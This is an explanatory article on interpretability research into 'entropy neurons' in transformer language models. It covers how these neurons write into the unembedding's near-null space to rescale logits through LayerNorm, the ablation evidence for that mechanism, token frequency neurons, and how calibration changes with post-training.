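# Entropy neurons and the unembedding null space: the work of Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues

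## How a language model sets its confidence, and how these neurons were first noticed

Entropy neurons are a small number of units in the last layer of a transformer language model that change how confident the model's next prediction is while mostly leaving the prediction itself unchanged. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text, and it can spread the probability widely or concentrate it on one token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how entropy neurons alter that spread. These neurons enlarge the vector that the model's final normalization step then scales down, which shrinks the scores used to compute the probabilities. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it produces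 its outputs.

### The last step of a prediction

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position in its input, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research runs, the vector has 768 entries and there are 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on one position at a time. The MLP block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream, x, and computes

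MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where the W's are learned matrices, the b's are learned biases and f is a nonlinear function. A neuron is one entry of the hidden layer f(W_in x + b_in), and GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them per layer. Its activation is a single number that varies with the input. Its output weights are a fixed vector of 768 entries, and what the neuron adds to the residual stream is the activation times that vector. Researchers label neurons by layer and index, counting layers from zero, so 11.2378 is neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

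After the last MLP block comes a final LayerNorm:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Here x is the residual stream itself, m(x) and Var(x) are the mean and variance of its entries, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learned vectors γ and β stretch and shift the result entry by entry. The denominator, in effect the standard deviation of the entries, is the LayerNorm scale. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then turns the normalized vector into logits, one score z for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

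p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, because the addition cancels in the fraction. Only differences between logits count.

Because no layers follow it, a last-layer neuron can affect the output in only two ways. It can directly raise some logits and lower others through W_U, or it can change the LayerNorm scale, which changes the size of everything else in the residual stream.

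### Entropy, loss and temperature

The entropy of the next-token distribution, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how spread out the distribution is, so high entropy means low confidence. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 10.8 (in natural logarithms) when all of GPT-2's tokens are equally likely. Ordinary language-model training reduces cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

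For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, with an entropy of 0.44. Halving every logit changes the probabilities to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and raises the entropy to 0.83, but keeps the tokens in the same order. If the first token is correct, the loss rises from 0.14 to 0.41; if the third is correct, it falls from 4.14 to 2.41. Lower confidence therefore raises the loss a little when the most likely token is correct, and lowers it much more when the correct token was given a very low probability.

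Setting the sampling temperature to 2 divides all logits by two. A larger LayerNorm scale has nearly the same effect from inside the model. The match is inexact because β makes a fixed contribution to the logits that isn't divided, and because a real neuron usually has some direct effect on them too.

Whether extra entropy helps depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence in its predictions matches how often they are right. When a calibrated model makes predictions with 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct. Raising the temperature adds entropy, which helps an overconfident model but makes an underconfident one worse. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size.

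### What "confidence" refers to

Entropy neurons act on next-token probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues concede that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence, which they do not define precisely. Two other quantities are also called confidence.

A model's confidence can mean the probability that its answer is correct. On a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, this can equal a next-token probability. The two can differ when an answer has several wordings. A model asked for the capital of France may begin "Paris" or "It's Paris", so its first-token distribution looks uncertain although the answer is not in doubt. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead draw 50 responses to each question, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's semantic confidence.

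The other is doubt that the model expresses in words, such as "I'm about 80% sure". These words are generated text and may not match the model's token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, varied the text before the answer, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens. The average token score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 settings, changing the preceding text reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower calibration error.

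The two can also differ a lot in calibration on the same benchmark. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before training as an assistant, the answer-letter probabilities had a calibration error of 0.066. When they asked the same model to state its confidence as a percentage, the error was 0.348. A neuron that improves the calibration of the answer-letter probabilities may not improve the calibration of the stated percentages.

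### Why training on text favours calibration

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) briefly gives the textbook reason to expect good calibration from cross-entropy training. The expected loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, and a model with those probabilities is calibrated.

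No real model reaches that minimum, though, so the argument proves less than it seems to. Nakkiran and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting probability away from the favoured answer whenever the model is 70% confident would lower the loss. If we count only whether the favoured answer is right, moving from 0.7 to 0.6 cuts the average loss slightly, from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect confidence calibration exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. They assume that training finds these corrections, which they call plausible, but this should hold only where the corrections are easy for the network to learn. A neuron that rescales all the logits at once looks like an easy way to apply such a correction at each token.

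Their results from more than 650 evaluations, on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, mostly fit the theory. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including small ones. Base models that first reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. This is consistent with the theory, because a network cannot easily predict the distribution of its final answers before it has written the reasoning.

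Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward function to score the model's outputs, and each update raises the probability of those that score better than expected. The objective doesn't stop an output's probability from rising above the frequency with which that output is right. Xie and colleagues argue that even a slight advantage, reinforced over many updates, makes the model nearly certain. A similar argument applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

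The evidence for this half is more mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration error on answer letters was 0.158 higher on average in instruction-tuned models using chat format than in their base models, but instruction tuning mixes several methods. Nakkiran and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses with cross-entropy loss were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO, which was markedly miscalibrated. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on identical data and report errors of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.135 after reinforcement learning and 0.117 after DPO. However, their starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and had an error of 0.163, so all three runs lowered the error. The experiment is therefore good evidence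 that supervised training repairs calibration, but only weak evidence that reinforcement learning damages it.

GPT-2 has had no post-training of this sort. Whatever its entropy neurons do, they came to do it under cross-entropy loss alone.

### High norms and almost no effect on the logits

Katz and Belinkov (2023) first noticed these neurons incidentally in *VISIT*, while using a tool they had built to draw a model's computation as a graph. The tool labels each internal vector with the tokens it would favour if the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix were applied to it directly. They ran 100 factual prompts through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, and found some neurons that were almost always active. Each of the last six layers had at least one that ranked among the layer's 100 most active neurons more than 85% of the time. These neurons' output weight vectors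 had exceptionally high norms, yet the token distributions they favoured were closer to uniform than usual. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and guessed that they act as regularizers, or as a sort of constant bias added to the residual stream. They did not test this guess with interventions. It also differs in an important way from later accounts, because a constant bias is the same for every input and cannot adjust confidence to the text at hand.

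Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (January 2024), found such neurons in a different way. They were mainly comparing copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points, to see which neurons recur, but they also examined the neurons' weights. Training with weight decay penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps a high norm is presumably useful to the model. Most of the high-norm neurons in their copy of GPT-2 Medium responded mainly to the marker that opens a text, but neuron 23.945 was unusual. It had the 15th largest norm in the model, yet its effect varied less across the logits than any other neuron's. It pushed all the logits by nearly the same amount, and softmax cancels a uniform push. The neuron therefore seemed to have almost no effect on the output, even though it was in the last layer, where a neuron can affect nothing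 else.

Gurnee and colleagues named the neuron an entropy neuron and proposed that it works through LayerNorm, squeezing the logits together much as a higher temperature would. To test this, they fixed its activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At higher values, the LayerNorm scale and the entropy rose dramatically, while the rank of the true next token hardly changed. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident. The comparison is weakened by the exclusion of the top tenth of neurons by norm from the random sample, since any neuron whose output weights have a large enough norm will raise the scale if its activation is forced high. The more telling result is therefore that entropy changed so much while the ranking stayed stable.

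They also found a counterpart in the layer before. The output weights of neuron 22.2882 have a cosine similarity of −0.886 with those of 23.945, where −1 would be exactly opposite, and forcing its activation up lowered both the LayerNorm scale and the average entropy. A look at the algebra shows how a neuron can shrink the scale by adding something. Write x for the rest of the residual stream, w for the neuron's output weights and n for its activation, with both vectors centred to have mean zero. The squared length of the sum is

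‖x + nw‖² = ‖x‖² + 2n(x·w) + n²‖w‖²

and the LayerNorm scale is proportional to its square root. If x already points partly against w, the middle term is negative, and a moderate activation cancels some of what was there. GPT-2 Small turned out to have an even more dramatic pair of opposed neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing an activation to a chosen value shows what a neuron can do, but the model might never use the neuron that way on its own. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy in some cases. The negative middle term above could produce this effect, but they did not determine the cause and said only that the true mechanism may be more complicated.

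Nobody had yet explained how such a long vector could pass through the unembedding matrix with so little effect (the answer involves a set of directions that the matrix maps almost to zero), or studied what the neurons do on ordinary text when their activations are left alone. Stolfo and colleagues took up both questions in work for the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Alessandro Stolfo of ETH Zürich and Ben Wu of the University of Sheffield led the work as equal contributors. Stolfo proposed the causal formulation, which separates a neuron's direct effect on the output from the part that passes through LayerNorm, and ran most of the experiments on the mechanism. Wu led the study of induction, in which a model recognizes repeated text and continues it. Neel Nanda supervised, and Xingyi Song and Mrinmaya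 Sachan advised on the experiments. The other two authors, Yonatan Belinkov and Wes Gurnee, had each worked on one of the earlier papers, and Nanda had also worked on Gurnee's, so the 2024 paper is more a continuation of those two projects than an independent check on them.

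## What the weights show: neurons that write where the unembedding barely reads

A neuron's output weights are fixed after training, so a search for entropy neurons can begin without running the model on any text. Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons whose output weights have a high norm but change all the logits by nearly the same amount. They then looked for directions in the residual stream that these neurons could write to without disturbing the logits, and found about a dozen that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero.

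### Norm and LogitVar

To measure how evenly a neuron pushes the logits, they used a score from Gurnee's earlier work called LogitVar:

LogitVar(w) = Var_t [ (r_t · w) / (‖r_t‖ ‖w‖) ]

Here w is the neuron's output weight vector, r_t is token t's row of W_U, and the variance is taken over all 50,257 tokens. The product r_t · w is how much one unit of activation would raise token t's logit if the LayerNorm scale were held fixed. Dividing it by the lengths of r_t and w gives the cosine of the angle between them.

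The score uses the variance of these cosines rather than their average size because softmax cancels any shift that all the logits share, however large. LogitVar only approximates a neuron's direct effect on the token probabilities, since the unembedding rows differ in length and a perfectly even shift therefore gives slightly uneven cosines, but it is close enough for a first screening.

Because the formula divides by ‖w‖, LogitVar depends only on the direction of the output weights. Their length is a separate criterion, and the case for it rests on weight decay. In its common form, each training step computes

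w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of the decay and g is the update that would reduce the loss. If ηλ is 0.0001 and g contributes nothing, 10,000 steps shrink w to 37% of its original length. A vector that is still long at the end of training has presumably had g rebuilding it all along, which means that the length was reducing the loss. For a last-layer neuron with a very low LogitVar, that benefit can hardly come from favouring particular tokens, so the LayerNorm scale is the obvious suspect. This is an inference about usefulness and not a measurement of it. A neuron's contribution is its activation times w, and the norm covers only half of that product.

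Stolfo and colleagues chose six neurons in GPT-2 Small that combined a high norm with a very low LogitVar.

### The directions below the drop

To see how a long vector can leave the logits almost alone, they took the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which rewrites it as a product of three simpler matrices:

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, v_1 to v_768, each of length one. Σ holds a singular value σ_i for each direction, from largest to smallest. The columns of U are perpendicular patterns over the vocabulary, u_1 to u_768, also of length one. Multiplying a vector x by W_U then amounts to splitting x into its components along the v_i, multiplying each component by its σ_i, and adding up that much of each pattern u_i:

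W_U x = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · x) u_i

A component of length 10 along a direction with a singular value of 0.01 changes the logits by a vector of length 0.1, spread over more than 50,000 tokens. A component of the same length along a direction with a singular value of 100 changes them by a vector of length 1,000.

In GPT-2 Small the singular values fall sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768. The shape of the matrix does not force this. W_U maps 768 dimensions into 50,257, so it has ample room to keep every direction distinct, and Stolfo and colleagues call it striking that training leaves a few of them almost unused. They call the space that these directions span an effective null space, because a true null space would have singular values of exactly zero. When they compared the six neurons' output weights with each v_i in turn, they found that all six write almost exclusively to directions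 below the drop. (A neuron writes to a direction, in the field's jargon, when its output weights point along it.)

This suggests another way to find such neurons. If V_0 is the matrix whose columns are the last k singular directions, then

ρ = ‖V_0ᵀ w‖ / ‖w‖

is the share of the neuron's norm that lies in the effective null space. It is a ratio of lengths, so the part inside and the part outside do not add up to one: a neuron with ρ = 0.9 still has a component of 0.44 times its norm outside the space. For GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set k = 12. A randomly chosen direction would then have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125, so values near one are far beyond chance. The neurons with the highest ρ were also those whose effect depended most on LayerNorm when the researchers ablated them.

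Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on LLaMA2 7B with k = 40 (about 1% of its 4,096 dimensions) and again found a distinct group of neurons that write mostly to the null space. They found the same broad pattern in GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without first subtracting their mean, but a longer vector is still divided by a larger number.

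Where the null space begins is partly the researchers' choice. Stolfo and colleagues counted 12 directions below a sharp drop in GPT-2 Small's singular values. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, also looked for a sharp drop in that model but counted 40. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, take the bottom 5% of directions, which is 205 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A neuron's ρ can only rise as k grows, so values from different papers are not directly comparable.

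### Where the near-zero values come from

Stolfo and colleagues process the weights before analysing them, which could in principle create part of the null space. They fold LayerNorm's scale factors γ into the matrix that follows and centre the weights applied to LayerNorm's output. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so the vector it passes on has no component along the all-ones direction (the direction in which all entries are equal). Subtracting each row's mean from the folded W_U therefore changes no logit, but it makes the product of W_U with the all-ones vector exactly zero, which creates one zero singular value by construction.

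They also subtract from each column of W_U its average over the vocabulary, which removes any shift common to all the logits. Because this removes a direction in vocabulary space, not the residual stream, it produces a near-zero singular value only if some residual-stream direction had been shifting all the logits almost equally.

The two centring steps each remove a single dimension, and a standard result on singular values shows that removing one dimension can add at most one value below any given cut-off. Centring can therefore account for only one or two of the dozen near-zero values in GPT-2 Small, and the rest must come from training. An entropy neuron can't use the zero at the all-ones direction, because LayerNorm discards that direction before it computes the scale. That zero can't inflate ρ either, because Stolfo and colleagues also centre the neurons' output weights.

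It is less clear why training would leave such a space. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of a vector to zero during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Dropout favors storing information redundantly, and redundancy among the 768 columns of W_U makes some singular values small. To test this, they compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout generally had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest.

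That last detail matters because a uniform reduction could have meant only that the whole matrix was smaller. But the comparison covers only one pair of small models and only their singular values. Stolfo and colleagues did not report whether the model with dropout had more or stronger entropy neurons, and they note that models without dropout may have them too. The comparison is decent evidence that dropout enlarges the null space, but it is still a hypothesis that dropout encourages entropy neurons to form.

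### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. It reuses the three tokens from the earlier temperature example, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, the LayerNorm scale is 1.5, and LayerNorm's β is zero for simplicity.

The squared length of the centred residual stream is the number of dimensions times the squared scale, 768 × 1.5² = 1,728. A neuron then adds a vector of length 72 that lies in the null space and is perpendicular to the existing residual stream. Squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add, so the squared length becomes 1,728 + 72² = 6,912, and the scale rises from 1.5 to √(6,912/768) = 3.

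The added vector contributes nothing to the logits, but it doubles the scale, so everything that does contribute is now divided by 3 instead of 1.5. The logits halve to 2, 1 and 0, just as they did with a temperature of 2. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83, and the tokens keep their order.

Like a higher temperature, the change helps only if the model was overconfident. The write would raise the average loss by 0.12 if the original probabilities matched the true frequencies, and lower it by 0.16 if the softened probabilities did.

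A write can also make the model more confident, if the null space already contains something for it to cancel. Suppose the residual stream starts where the example ended, with a component of +72 along some null-space direction and a scale of 3. A second neuron writes along the same direction with the opposite sign:

| Second write | Null-space component afterwards | LayerNorm scale | Probability of top token | Entropy |
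|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +72 | 3.00 | 0.665 | 0.83 |
| −36 | +36 | 1.98 | 0.788 | 0.62 |
| −72 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.867 | 0.44 |
| −144 | −72 | 3.00 | 0.665 | 0.83 |
| −180 | −108 | 4.18 | 0.580 | 0.95 |

The output distribution sharpens until the neuron's write has cancelled the existing component. A larger write softens it again, and a large enough one leaves the model less confident than it was at the start. The same neuron, with the same output weights, can therefore raise entropy on some inputs and lower it on others. The weights show that the neuron can change entropy, but the direction of the change depends on its activation and on what else is in the residual stream.

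*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the unembedding's effective null space holds a substantial part of the residual stream's norm. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions, or latents. Ablating some of the latents in the null space changed output entropy much more than ablating random latents did, apparently through RMSNorm, but ablating other null-space latents hardly changed it. A component that writes into the null space therefore doesn't necessarily regulate entropy.

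Some of what the null space holds seems to serve a different purpose, which is to carry information about the context to later layers. Kuleshova and Volodichev's team shuffled the contents of the bottom 205 directions between token positions in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B. They tested the model on questions where a supplied passage contradicts a well-known fact. The shuffling reduced how often the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the factual one, from 88% to 22%. Shuffling other directions, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, lowered it only to 81%. In Llama 3.1 8B the fall was milder, from 83% to 65%. Later layers can use this information because their own weight matrices need not ignore the directions that W_U largely ignores. No layers follow a last-layer neuron, so only the final normalization can use what it writes there.

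### Low norms in Llama-3-8B

Entropy neurons don't always have high norms, though that was the first property anyone noticed about them. Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ in the last layers of five models, with no requirement on norm. The selected neurons had high norms in GPT-2, as expected, but in Llama-3-8B their norms were relatively low compared with those of other neurons in the layer. The researchers concluded that LogitVar and ρ are the criteria that matter.

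A neuron with short output weights can still change the scale substantially if its activation is large, so the weight norm alone doesn't show whether these neurons affect entropy. Large activations are possible in Llama-3-8B because its activation function multiplies two learned quantities and has no fixed upper limit. When Tighidet and colleagues ablated the selected neurons, the model switched between remembered facts and the prompt's claims more often than after nearly all ablations of random neurons. This suggests that the selected neurons influence the model's output, but the experiment did not measure entropy. It is safer to conclude only that a search restricted to high-norm neurons can miss some that write to the null space.

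### Do the weights change after post-training?

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, often makes a model overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports this for several post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Entropy neurons are a possible cause, and Du, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated them in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by comparing weights.

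In the last layer of each model, they kept the quarter of neurons with the highest norms and picked the ten with the lowest LogitVar. The base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B shared eight of their ten neurons. The two versions of Mistral 7B shared nine, as did those of Llama 2 7B. Versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning shared all ten with the base model for Llama 3.1 and eight for Mistral. Two random lists of ten from several thousand candidates would rarely share even one neuron, so post-training clearly keeps most of the same neurons on the list.

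Du and colleagues also divided each shared neuron's norm by the absolute value of the logarithm of its LogitVar. This ratio averaged 0.088. The difference between versions was less than 1% of that average in four of the five comparisons and about 2% for Llama 2. They concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence.

The weights are evidence against the idea that post-training creates a new set of entropy neurons or changes the direction in which the old ones write, but they don't establish the broader conclusion. Du and colleagues didn't measure activations, and a neuron with the same output weights will have a different effect if its activation changes. That activation depends on the neuron's input weights and on every earlier layer, and post-training can change all of these. For example, in *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) disabled five attention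 heads that copy from earlier text and found that the activations of entropy neurons typically fell. As the worked example showed, even the same activation can have a different effect if the rest of the residual stream has changed.

The comparison would also rule out too many neurons. Du and colleagues found that the distributions of norms and LogitVar across all the neurons in the last layer were very similar before and after post-training. If such similarity ruled out a role in the confidence change, it would come close to ruling out the whole layer.

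The ten neurons they compared may also not have been the ones that matter most, because their selection rule discards the three quarters of neurons with the lowest norms. In Llama-3-8B, a close relative of one of their models, the neurons that write most clearly to the null space have relatively low norms.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed entropy less in a fine-tuned version than in the original. To find out whether post-training has a similar effect, researchers would have to run base and instruct models on the same text, compare how strongly the neurons fire, and ablate them in both.

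## What ablation shows: how much of the effect passes through LayerNorm

The weights show that entropy neurons write into the effective null space, but not how much this matters on real text. To measure that, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time and computed the change in loss twice, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it fixed at its original value. If most of a neuron's effect disappears when the scale is fixed, the neuron works mainly through LayerNorm.

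### Total and direct effects

The ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text. If x is the final residual stream, n_i the activation of neuron i, n̄_i its average and w_i its output weights, the ablated residual stream is

x⁻ⁱ = x + (n̄_i − n_i) w_i

This mean ablation keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only its variation from token to token. Ablating a neuron that added the same vector at every token would have no effect, so the test is also relevant to Katz and Belinkov's guess that these neurons act as a constant bias.

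The total effect is the average absolute change in loss:

TE(i) = E | L(W_U LN(x)) − L(W_U LN(x⁻ⁱ)) |

Here L is the cross-entropy loss after softmax, and E is the average over tokens. For the direct effect, the ablated residual stream goes through a version of LayerNorm that still divides by the original scale:

DE(i) = E | L(W_U LN(x)) − L(W_U [γ ⊙ (x⁻ⁱ − m(x⁻ⁱ)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β]) |

The quantity 1 − DE(i)/TE(i) is the LayerNorm-mediated fraction. It is 0 if fixing the scale makes no difference and 1 if the neuron has no effect once the scale is fixed. Stolfo and colleagues used this fraction instead of measuring the effect through LayerNorm directly because they wanted neurons whose direct effect was small. A neuron whose output weight vector has a large norm can have a large effect through LayerNorm and also strongly boost a particular token.

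A formula from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, makes the difference between the two effects concrete. They derived it for attention heads, but the algebra is the same for a last-layer neuron. Let S and S′ be the scales before and after the ablation, z a token's original logit, and d the change in that logit if the scale stayed at S. Leaving β aside, the actual change is

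Δz = (S/S′ − 1) z + (S/S′) d

Fixing the scale makes S′ equal to S, which leaves only d. For a neuron that writes entirely into the null space, d is zero for every token, so an ablation that lets the scale change multiplies all the logits by S/S′. In the earlier worked example, S/S′ is 3/1.5, so removing the neuron's write doubles the logits.

Stolfo and colleagues ran the test on 25,600 tokens of C4, a corpus of web text, and compared the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons from the same model. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases a small fraction of it, and LayerNorm mediated about 80% of their effect.

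Mean ablation gives stronger evidence than the forced activations Gurnee and colleagues used, because it starts from the activations the model produces on ordinary text. Measuring the fraction of the effect that passes through LayerNorm also makes it harder to mistake any neuron with a large output weight norm for an entropy neuron, since large output weights that point outside the null space also produce a large direct effect.

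### Two limits of the measure

Both effects use absolute changes in loss, so they don't show whether a neuron helps or does harm. In the worked example, the neuron's LayerNorm-mediated fraction is exactly 1, whatever the true frequencies of the three tokens. If those frequencies match the sharper probabilities, the neuron does harm and its total effect is 0.34; if they match the softened ones, it helps and its total effect is 0.51.

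The fraction of the effect mediated by LayerNorm is not strictly a share of the total, because the direct route and the route through LayerNorm can change the loss in opposite directions. If an ablation would raise the loss by 0.3 at a fixed scale, but the change in scale lowers it by 0.2, the total effect is 0.1 and the fraction is (0.1 − 0.3)/0.1 = −2. "80% mediated by LayerNorm" therefore means only that fixing the scale shrinks the average absolute change in loss by 80%.

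### Differences between models

The fraction was also about 80% in LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The samples for the larger models were smaller (12,800 tokens for Phi-2 and 7,680 each for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B), but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

In Pythia and Gemma, the neurons that write most clearly to the null space keep more than half of their effect when the scale can't change. The mechanism found in GPT-2 Small therefore accounts for much less of what the corresponding neurons do in some other models. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings are the cause, but they did not test this. The difference may also arise partly because even a neuron with a high ρ can have a sizeable component outside the null space.

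Stolfo and colleagues also mean-ablated last-layer neurons in LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens, recording the change in entropy and how often the most likely token changed. For one group of neurons, a high fraction of the effect passed through LayerNorm. Ablating these neurons had a large effect on entropy but seldom changed the most likely token.

Ablating entropy neurons does sometimes change the model's answer, however. When Tighidet and colleagues ablated a set of them together in Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the model's memory nor the prompt switched to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.3% after random ablations. Rescaling alone can't cause such switches, so they must come from the neurons' remaining direct effects or from LayerNorm's bias, β.

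### Token frequency neurons

A model with little information about the next token can default to predicting each token about as often as it occurs in text overall. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from this frequency distribution. They used Pythia 410M because its developers had published its training corpus, the Pile, which made it possible to count how often each token occurs. Across 10,000 tokens, the model's higher-entropy outputs tended to be closer to the frequency distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

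Their test parallels the one for LayerNorm, but instead of fixing the scale it fixes one direction in the space of logits. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average over the vocabulary, which gives a vector v with one entry per token. If l and l⁻ⁱ are the logits before and after ablating neuron i, the adjusted logits are

l̃ = l⁻ⁱ + [(l·v − l⁻ⁱ·v) / ‖v‖²] v

This restores the component along v to its original value and keeps the rest of the ablation. The direct effect is the average absolute change in loss from l to l̃. The fraction mediated by token frequency is one minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect.

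Some last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M had a substantial fraction of their effect along the frequency direction. Ablating them changed the divergence from the frequency distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues named the first group token frequency neurons. They found others in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B with fractions of about 0.6, though in GPT-2 Small ablating the entropy neurons changed the divergence considerably more. Some neurons in those two models had clearly negative fractions, which means their effect along the frequency direction partly cancels their other effects.

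Both kinds of neuron can change the logits' component along v. An entropy neuron that shrinks all the logits also shrinks this component, so it can bring the output closer to the frequency distribution as a side effect. A token frequency neuron changes the component directly, by raising some logits and lowering others through the unembedding matrix.

Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, because its output weights project negatively onto v. Yet a higher activation brings the output closer to the frequency distribution and lowers the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

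For example, suppose three tokens make up 60%, 30% and 10% of all text, and the model gives them probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Subtracting v from the logits lowers the most common token's logit and raises the rarest token's, which changes the probabilities to 79%, 16% and 5%. These are closer to the overall frequencies, and the entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.63.

### Removing LayerNorm from the model

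In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Luca Baroni and colleagues removed the scaling step and retrained the model to work without it. This is a more drastic intervention than fixing the scale for one calculation.

The method comes from Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), which dealt with GPT-2 Small. Heimersheim replaced the scale in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over a sample of text. Replacing all the scales at once broke the model irreparably, so he replaced them gradually and fine-tuned the model in between. Baroni's team extended the method to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and added a training penalty that keeps the final LayerNorm's scale similar from token to token. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in. On held-out web text, the loss of GPT-2 Medium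 was 2.764 without LayerNorm and 2.739 in the control.

Stolfo and colleagues then mean-ablated the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, chosen for their high norm relative to LogitVar. In the original model, ablating all three lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation had almost no effect on entropy or loss.

A neuron that only rescales the logits should change the loss only slightly. When a model's overall temperature is already about right, raising it a little increases the loss on some tokens about as much as it reduces it on others. If the probabilities in the three-token example match the true frequencies, a temperature of 1.02 raises the entropy by about 3% and the average loss by 0.03%. The thirtyfold gap in GPT-2 Medium therefore supports the claim that these neurons mainly adjust confidence. It also means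 that they contribute little to the model's average performance. Baroni's team reports that ablating any one of the three neurons raised the loss, so they do seem to help on balance. Stolfo and colleagues' test could not show this because it measured absolute changes.

The disappearance of the effect confirms that the mechanism depends on LayerNorm, but it adds little to the evidence from fixing the scale in the original model. Once the scale is a constant, S and S′ are always equal, so a write into the null space must lose its effect. The result could have been different only if fine-tuning had given the neurons another way to affect the logits, for example by turning their output weights away from the null space, but Baroni's team found the same neurons in every version of the model, still writing mostly to the null space.

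Another complication is that these neurons also weakened in the fine-tuned control, so only the further drop from the control to the model without LayerNorm is clearly due to the removal. The null space was slightly smaller after fine-tuning, which may partly explain the weakening in the control, but the team says in its forum post about *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that it has no good explanation.

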